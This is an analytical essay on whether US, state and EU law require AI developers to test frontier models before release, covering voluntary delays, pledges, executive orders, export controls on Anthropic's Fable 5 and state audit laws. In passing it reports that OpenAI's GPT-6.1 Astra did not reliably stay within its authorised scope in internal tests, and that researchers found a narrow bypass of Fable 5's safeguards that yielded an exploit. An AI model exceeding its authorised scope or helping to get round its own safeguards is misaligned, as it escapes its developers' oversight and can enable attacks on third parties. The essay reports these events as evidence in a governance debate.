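Companies sometimes delay a model even when nobody can force them to. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their systems. Anthropic stated in the system card that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had not required the decision. The decision therefore came from the judgement of the company's leaders, who had dropped the pledge to pause two months earlier.

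OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of a model held back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids deployment until the company has sufficiently minimised certain risks, so it may have been following its own rule. But OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, and different leaders could have launched the model on the same results.

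Amodei announced several delays on 30 November, and some headlines confused them. The delay of at least six weeks applies to Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training. Anthropic moved the start from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. He denied that an incident, or a credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

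Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions. The pause in releases has no announced end date, and it probably matters more to evaluators than the six-week delay because it gives them time with a finished model.

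No law seems to have required any of this. Since April, Anthropic's policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it thinks fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. But the policy may have played some part. Anthropic had activated part of it shortly before the announcement, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish article based on a Financial Times report.

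Some people doubted that the training delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing the original schedule. There are signs that the sacrifice was real, though. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

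The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since the company had been listed for less than two weeks and its share price had fallen a long way since its debut. But the rise is a counterexample to the claim that shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

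These decisions show that companies do sometimes show restraint voluntarily, but that it depends heavily on circumstances. In the same month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6 Astra while the UK AI Security Institute was still running its most important experiments. An evaluator couldn't have predicted from the published framework that OpenAI would delay one launch and not the other.

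### Pledges made in Seoul and Washington

Sixteen AI companies made joint promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in those frameworks. As written, this second promise is stronger than most laws, but each company chooses its own thresholds, and no institution is responsible for deciding whether a company has crossed them.

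The promise to publish a framework was easy to check, and many companies kept it, at least in form. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. It is much harder to tell whether companies have kept the promise to hold back dangerous models, because the frameworks rarely define an intolerable risk in measurable terms.

Disputes over simpler promises have also ended without a ruling. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the question.

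Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier pledges. Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, so the scores may understate compliance.

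Promises with a date and a measurable result are easier to judge. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for what they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, but it published enough for a critic to ask sensible questions about the comparison with the bug bounty.

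The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers an outside auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and too recent to have a record of compliance. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company has appointed the auditor and committee the accord asks for, but they may learn much less about whether either has ever delayed a launch.

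### When a broken promise counts as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it might be able to use it against AI companies that break their safety policies.

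Suppose Heron's developer had promised on its website that an outside evaluator would finish testing every model before release. The developer launches Heron on 18 March, eight days before the evaluator's full report is due. If the promise was still posted that day, it misled any customer who chose Heron because of it. The case against the developer would be stronger if the system card also claimed that outside testing was complete.

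The case would be much weaker if the developer had openly withdrawn the promise on 10 March, before those customers signed up. There might be no case at all if it had only promised to use outside evaluators "where appropriate", because nobody could prove that statement false. A precise promise therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. This may help explain the cautious wording that Stelling and colleagues found, and it gives a company's lawyers a reason to remove the details that evaluators need.

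Investors can also sue. Under the main American rule against securities fraud, they have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something important, that they relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money as a result. If the error is in the documents for a public share offering, they usually don't have to prove intent, which matters for Anthropic since its listing in November. Courts tend to dismiss claims based on general statements, such as "we take safety seriously", because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them.

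Suppose an investor paid $100 for a share in Heron's developer, and the price drops to $80 when a newspaper reveals that the company launched before the promised testing was finished. If the whole drop came from that news, the investor has lost $20 and can try to recover it. If the price doesn't move, the investor has no loss to recover, even though the company skipped the same testing and its users ran the same risk.

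Both kinds of case depend on a false statement. A developer that never promised a test deceives nobody by skipping it, and one that admits skipping a test is safer in court than one that hides it. Any damages in the investors' case go to shareholders, even if the people most at risk from the model never owned shares or used the product.

The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes come closer to requiring the missing test. It has required companies that misled people about privacy to set up compliance programmes and pay for regular outside assessments. A similar order against an AI developer could lead to better testing of its later models. But investigations take months or years, and by then the model that should have had the test would be in use or already replaced.

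California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, without proof that anyone was misled. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Launching early might well violate a firm promise to wait for an evaluator's report, but a company that promised only to consider the report could read it just before launch and go ahead.

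## Does US federal law require testing before release?

No federal statute or order in force in early December 2026 requires a developer to test an AI model before releasing it, or to wait while someone else tests it. The exceptions are some products that contain AI, such as medical devices, which need approval from their own regulators. California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own safety framework, but federal law has no equivalent for frontier models. Developers voluntarily let the federal government test many models. In June 2026, the government also forced two versions of a model off the market using export law, which does not require testing.

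### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden signed the closest thing to a federal testing rule, *Executive Order 14110*, in October 2023. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until the department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

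Companies had to report how they protected a model from theft, how it had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute, was supposed to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

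Release didn't depend on the results either. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) describes the 2023 order as compelling companies to share results before public release, but the order's reporting clause required information "on an ongoing basis" and didn't mention release. Heron's developer could have reported that its model had helped a novice plan a pathogen, described the filter it had added, and launched the same day, though the government would at least have known about the danger. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, and his own 2026 order did not restore the duty to report.

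### What the testing agreements allow

Federal testers now get access to models by agreement. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

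Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The figure may also include tests of models already on sale, since the agreements cover those too.

None of this lets CAISI approve, delay or block a model. An agency needs authority from Congress to stop a company from selling something, and CAISI has no such authority over AI releases. A developer could promise by contract to wait for CAISI's verdict, but the announcement doesn't mention one doing so. It describes the purpose as sharing information, helping the government understand AI, and "driving voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model could break into a power company's network, it could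 tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer could still release the model.

The announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by 21 May (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*). But the agreements seem to have remained in effect, because CAISI kept testing models that summer.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed his own order, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, covers frontier models in three clauses.

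Clause (a) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. Because only cyber ability counts, the order would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its own model scored.

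The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards as an outside check. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. The federation considers the added time and cost manageable.

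Clause (b) provides for a voluntary framework under which developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help it choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early. These partners might include banks, hospitals and utilities that want to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model. The order doesn't specify how an organisation qualifies.

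Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* credits the clause to David Sacks, the president's adviser, who feared that the biggest companies would capture a licensing system and use it against smaller rivals. But the clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Elsewhere, the order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

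Under clause (b) of the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The public launch may come later, and the order sets no minimum gap between the two. Many readers took the order to set a 30-day review before public release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reported that companies are asked to submit models 30 days before release, and Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, described up to 30 days of assessment before release. Both made clear that companies have a choice, but implied that the period ends later than it does.

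Suppose the NSA finds that Heron is a covered frontier model. Its developer plans to release it to a group of banks and hospitals on 18 March and to everyone else on 8 April. The developer could give the government access on 16 February, 30 days before the first release, or on 15 March, three days before, because 30 days is a maximum. It could also move the public launch up to 19 March, or decline to take part. If government testers were still working on 18 March, the order would not stop the developer from releasing Heron to the banks and hospitals.

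The longest US window, 30 calendar days, is about 21 business days, close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. But a developer that follows the Code has to give a reason for offering much less, while giving the US government only three days is consistent with the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if big developers stay out, if the threshold covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also points out that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

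### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump had planned to sign a different version on 21 May. He called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the text and that it could have been a "blocker" when the United States was ahead of China.

Gold and Holmes reported for CNN that one draft had a review period of up to 90 days before launch, while some companies wanted about 14, according to people who knew about the discussions. Broadband Breakfast relays a similar New York Times report that developers would hand over their models between 14 and 90 days before public release. The signed order seems to have changed both the length of the period and its end point, which was the public launch in the reported drafts but is release to trusted partners in the final text.

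Accounts disagree about whether the draft would have made testing mandatory. The Next Web says, without giving a source, that the 90-day review was mandatory and that the government would have gained formal authority to evaluate models. CNN's sources and AP's source for *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology* described a voluntary agreement, as did reports in the New York Times and Politico. The review was therefore probably voluntary, though officials may have circulated several versions of the draft. Trump apparently believed that even a voluntary review could hold companies back, which would make sense if he expected them to find it hard to refuse.

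The administration also considered setting up a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a separate draft order to create one circulated internally but did not advance.

### What is known of the August framework

The White House says officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian summary of Axios' reporting, quotes an official as saying that a document can be unclassified and still stay private. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September,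 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

It isn't clear how much the companies knew about the framework in advance. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that those three companies and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August. The two accounts could both be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the government's existing evaluations.

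There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers might learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on how long testers get or who may see the results. Without seeing those rules, a developer that missed the briefing can't tell what it would be agreeing to. Because the threshold is secret too, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered. It has to ask the government, which then learns about the model even if the developer never offers access.

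### The order that took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners.

Fable 5 had been tested more than most models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also said, in remarks quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, that a bug bounty that ran for more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak.

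Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and there were penalties for breaking it. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

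Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it inform a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports because of the risk of use by foreign military-intelligence services. Such a notice, known as an "is informed" letter, can bind the company immediately, without a public rule for the whole industry. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

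It is uncertain whether the law reaches that far. Export rules have covered software and electronic transfers of technical data for decades, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model itself. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply. If not, the government would have much weaker grounds for using such a letter against a model that stays on its developer's servers. The question remains unresolved because Anthropic complied while it negotiated and the government withdrew the controls within three weeks.

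Unlike the letter, none of the evaluations had been binding, and no law had required them before launch. Another company's report, not the evaluations, led to the order after the model was already on sale. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The government had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before it acted, so neither Anthropic nor its testers could have known in advance what result would be good enough.

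The danger may have been small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The company argued that the government would essentially halt new releases across the industry if it applied the same standard to everyone.

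There is still a case for what the government did. Thousands of hours of testing had missed a technique that Amazon's researchers found, and pre-deployment tests will always miss some. Officials therefore need a quick way to restrict a model after release. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which would have been sensible if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. An emergency power would fit such a process if officials had to give reasons and base the decision on a test that others could repeat.

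Testing played a larger part in lifting the order. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to return Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

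CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". He announced this approval four weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme for new models. For those 18 days, Anthropic in effect needed government approval for release, but no published rule set out what it had to prove or how long the government could take.

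### Is voluntary review compulsory in practice?

By late July, people were asking whether the new framework would be "truly voluntary" (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). A company that has watched the government shut down a rival's product may not feel free to refuse a request for access.

OpenAI's behaviour that June is the best evidence for this view. CNA reports that the company delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. The request came while Fable 5 was still off the market. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked the government picking the customers. OpenAI was probably under some pressure, since it accepted the arrangement despite objecting to part of it, though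 it may also have had its own reasons to be careful.

Anthropic also made promises while it was trying to get the controls lifted. It agreed to "work diligently" with the government on standards and releases for future models, according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It separately promised to give officials expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security. These promises resemble OpenAI's to the attorneys general because each company made them to an authority that could seriously harm it, but Anthropic's are much vaguer. Agreeing to "work diligently" doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait for a test result, and the company can dispute whether a given model is a material advance.

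The government can also pressure developers as a customer. In early 2026 the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million deal with Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. AP reports that in February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, not over testing, but it shows that officials are willing to punish a developer by refusing to buy from it.

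A presidential memorandum of 5 June gives agencies a more direct reason to ask for tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires national-security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, robust and controllable. An agency could reasonably insist on an evaluation before buying a model, but the developer could still release the model to everyone else without one. Procurement rules also give the government no leverage over a company with no government business to lose. Anthropic had already lost much of that business by June, which may be one reason officials turned to export law.

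The pressure on a developer to accept government testing depends on how long the testing would delay the launch. Suppose that Heron earns $5 million a day, and that an order like the one in June would take it off the market for 18 days, costing $90 million. A 30-day delay for testing would cost $150 million, so the developer would lose less by refusing, even if refusal made an order certain. But if most of the testing took place while the developer was preparing the launch anyway, the delay might be only five days and cost $25 million. Accepting the testing would then be cheaper if refusal raised the chance of an order by more than 28 percentage points, since 28% of $90 million is about $25 million.

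Government contracts lower that figure. If refusal also added a 10% risk of losing a $200 million contract, the expected loss from that alone would be $20 million. A rise of about six percentage points in the chance of an order would cover the remaining $5 million. These figures are invented, and they leave out customers who might never return after a sudden shutdown. Even so, a company would probably accept a short review that fits into its launch schedule much more readily than a long one that delays sales.

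Anthropic's experience suggests that a company gets little protection by cooperating. It had given the US government access before launch, but still received the order after refusing a later request to pause. Developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a White House request to hold back a model is dangerous, and that letting officials test it beforehand doesn't make them safe.

The claim that review is compulsory in practice is therefore partly right. A large American developer would find it hard to refuse if senior officials asked it to delay a model that worried them. But this pressure falls short of a duty to test, because officials may not ask about a model whose dangers are biological or one from a company they have good relations with, and a new administration may not ask at all. The pressure also doesn't help a private evaluator when a developer cuts short the evaluator's testing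 time.

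## Which state, European and other laws require evaluation?

If a developer cuts short an outside evaluator's testing time, American state law helps the evaluator little more than federal law does. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their tests, but each developer chooses the tests. The European Union requires testing. China requires some companies to complete a security assessment before they open a service to the public.

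### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers frontier developers, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties that concern testing apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and only they can be fined.

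The act requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including setting thresholds for dangerous abilities, reviewing assessments before deciding to deploy a model, and using outside evaluators. The act doesn't set the thresholds or name the tests. A company that rarely uses outside evaluators could apparently meet the requirement by saying so in its framework.

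At or before each release, the developer must also publish a report summarising the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by saying so.

The report is due when a developer first makes a model available to a third party for use. If Heron's developer gave the model to a group of banks on 18 March and to everyone else on 8 April, the report would be due on 18 March. Giving an evaluator access earlier wouldn't make the report due, because the act excludes access that is mainly for evaluation.

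The assessments concern only "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a model might contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as give expert-level help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. A developer might therefore not test how much Heron helps a human hacker, although cyber ability is the only ability that Executive Order 14409 covers.

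The act requires each large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The public can't obtain them through a records request.

SB 53 has the most force when a company has made a precise promise. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. But the developer can change the framework first. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to wait for its evaluator's final report before launching, but deletes the promise on 17 March and launches the next day. The act gives it 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so customers might not learn of the change until 16 April.

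Leaving the old framework online during those 30 days would be risky, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. It also forbids such statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. If Heron's system card mentioned that independent experts had examined the model but omitted their advice to delay the launch, the attorney general might argue that the card was misleading. A developer that published the change on 17 March and described the unfinished testing honestly would probably be safe.

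The penalty is small for a company of this size. In the earlier example, Heron earned $5 million a day, so launching eight days before the evaluator's report would bring in $40 million. A $1 million fine would equal less than five hours of sales. The act allows injunctions only under its employee protections and gives the attorney general no specific power to hold back a model.

Those protections could still help evaluators indirectly. A developer may not stop employees responsible for assessing safety risks from telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. An engineer in such a role who knew that the company had skipped a promised test could therefore tell the attorney general. The protections seem to cover only the developer's own employees, so an outside evaluator with a confidentiality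 agreement would need other protection.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that regulate the people who check AI systems. Neither requires a developer to be checked.

SB 813 creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can apply for this status, what expertise they need, and when they lose it. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit as a condition of releasing a model. A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework.

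Developers might use an audit to prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Suppose an attacker uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers and the hospital sues Heron's developer. The developer could present its audit to show that it took care, but the court could still find it liable. How much an audit helps a company will depend on how courts treat the first few.

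The new organisations may accept payment at market rates from the developers they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. They must also be free of the developer's control. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The clearinghouse proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would address this problem.

AB 1405 requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a financial interest that would impair their independence. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

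SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the term the same way, an evaluator who only measures what a model can do probably won't have to register. The registry should make it easier to find an auditor with no obvious conflict of interest, but it won't create demand for such auditors.

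### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that version with a less strict text, close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It applies from 1 January 2027.

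The final act uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it too requires a framework, a report at or before release, and truthful statements. The framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, which may make vague frameworks harder to defend. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

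New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement, but the statement contains no test results. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. The company renews it every two years or when the information changes, not for each new model.

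Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid costs. The rule shows that a state can make permission to operate depend on a document. New York could have required an evaluator's report in the same way, but it requires an address and a list of shareholders instead.

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois's SB 315, signed in early July 2026, is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with laws that leave the public to rely mainly on documents developers write about themselves.

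The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. As in New York, fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor then reports any failure to comply and makes recommendations.

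The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has more detailed audit rules, at least in the engrossed version printed before final passage. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The developer must provide all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking, which protects secrets but slows a long audit.

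Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The engrossed text doesn't require the company to follow the auditor's recommendations for improving its compliance, or to explain why it hasn't. But the redacted report is public, and next year's auditor can look at the same weakness again.

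An annual audit checks whether a company did what its framework promised, whereas an evaluation before each release tests what the model can do. Suppose Heron launches on 18 March 2028 and the auditor arrives in November. The auditor could discover that the company had promised to wait for the evaluator's report but launched eight days before it was due. By then, customers would have been using Heron for about eight months, and the auditor would have had no duty to test whether it could break into a network.

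One audit may also have to cover several models. A company that kept up Anthropic's pace between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would release five models a year, and each could have new abilities that need separate evaluation. An auditor can check all five launches against the framework, but can't delay any that have already happened.

The audit also depends on what the company wrote in its framework. If the framework promises only to consult outside experts "as appropriate", the auditor may find that the company complied even if it consulted nobody. An evaluator testing whether Heron can attack a network doesn't depend on the framework in this way, since the developer's promises don't change what Heron can do.

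Audits can uncover problems that evaluators would miss, though. An evaluator with a model for five days seldom learns whether the company's staff ran all their own tests, or whether a senior manager overruled them. The engrossed text requires the auditor to assess the company's internal controls, including whether the people responsible for safety have real authority. An auditor who found that training delays kept cutting into testers' time could recommend postponing the next launch. An audit can tell a company whether its testing process works, but finding out whether a new model is dangerous takes an evaluation, which Illinois does not require.

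### The European duty to test

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, whether or not the providers have promised to. The evaluations must use protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also carry out and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and assess and mitigate the risks. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These duties are separate from the duties for high-risk systems that the EU has postponed.

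The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that level. The act sets no minimum revenue, and a company based in California has to comply if it puts its model on the European market. The act would require evaluation of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but the state duties described above would not apply to it.

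Article 55 does not state when the evaluation must take place, but the act's introductory recitals refer to evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. Still, a developer that tested a model only after launch would struggle to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks of putting it on sale.

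The recitals also mention testing by internal or independent outside teams, as appropriate, so a provider can comply with the act without an outside evaluator if its own testing is good enough. The act also does not require the provider to send its results to the Commission and wait for consent before each launch.

### What signatories of the Code promise

Until the EU has formal technical standards, companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with Article 55. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

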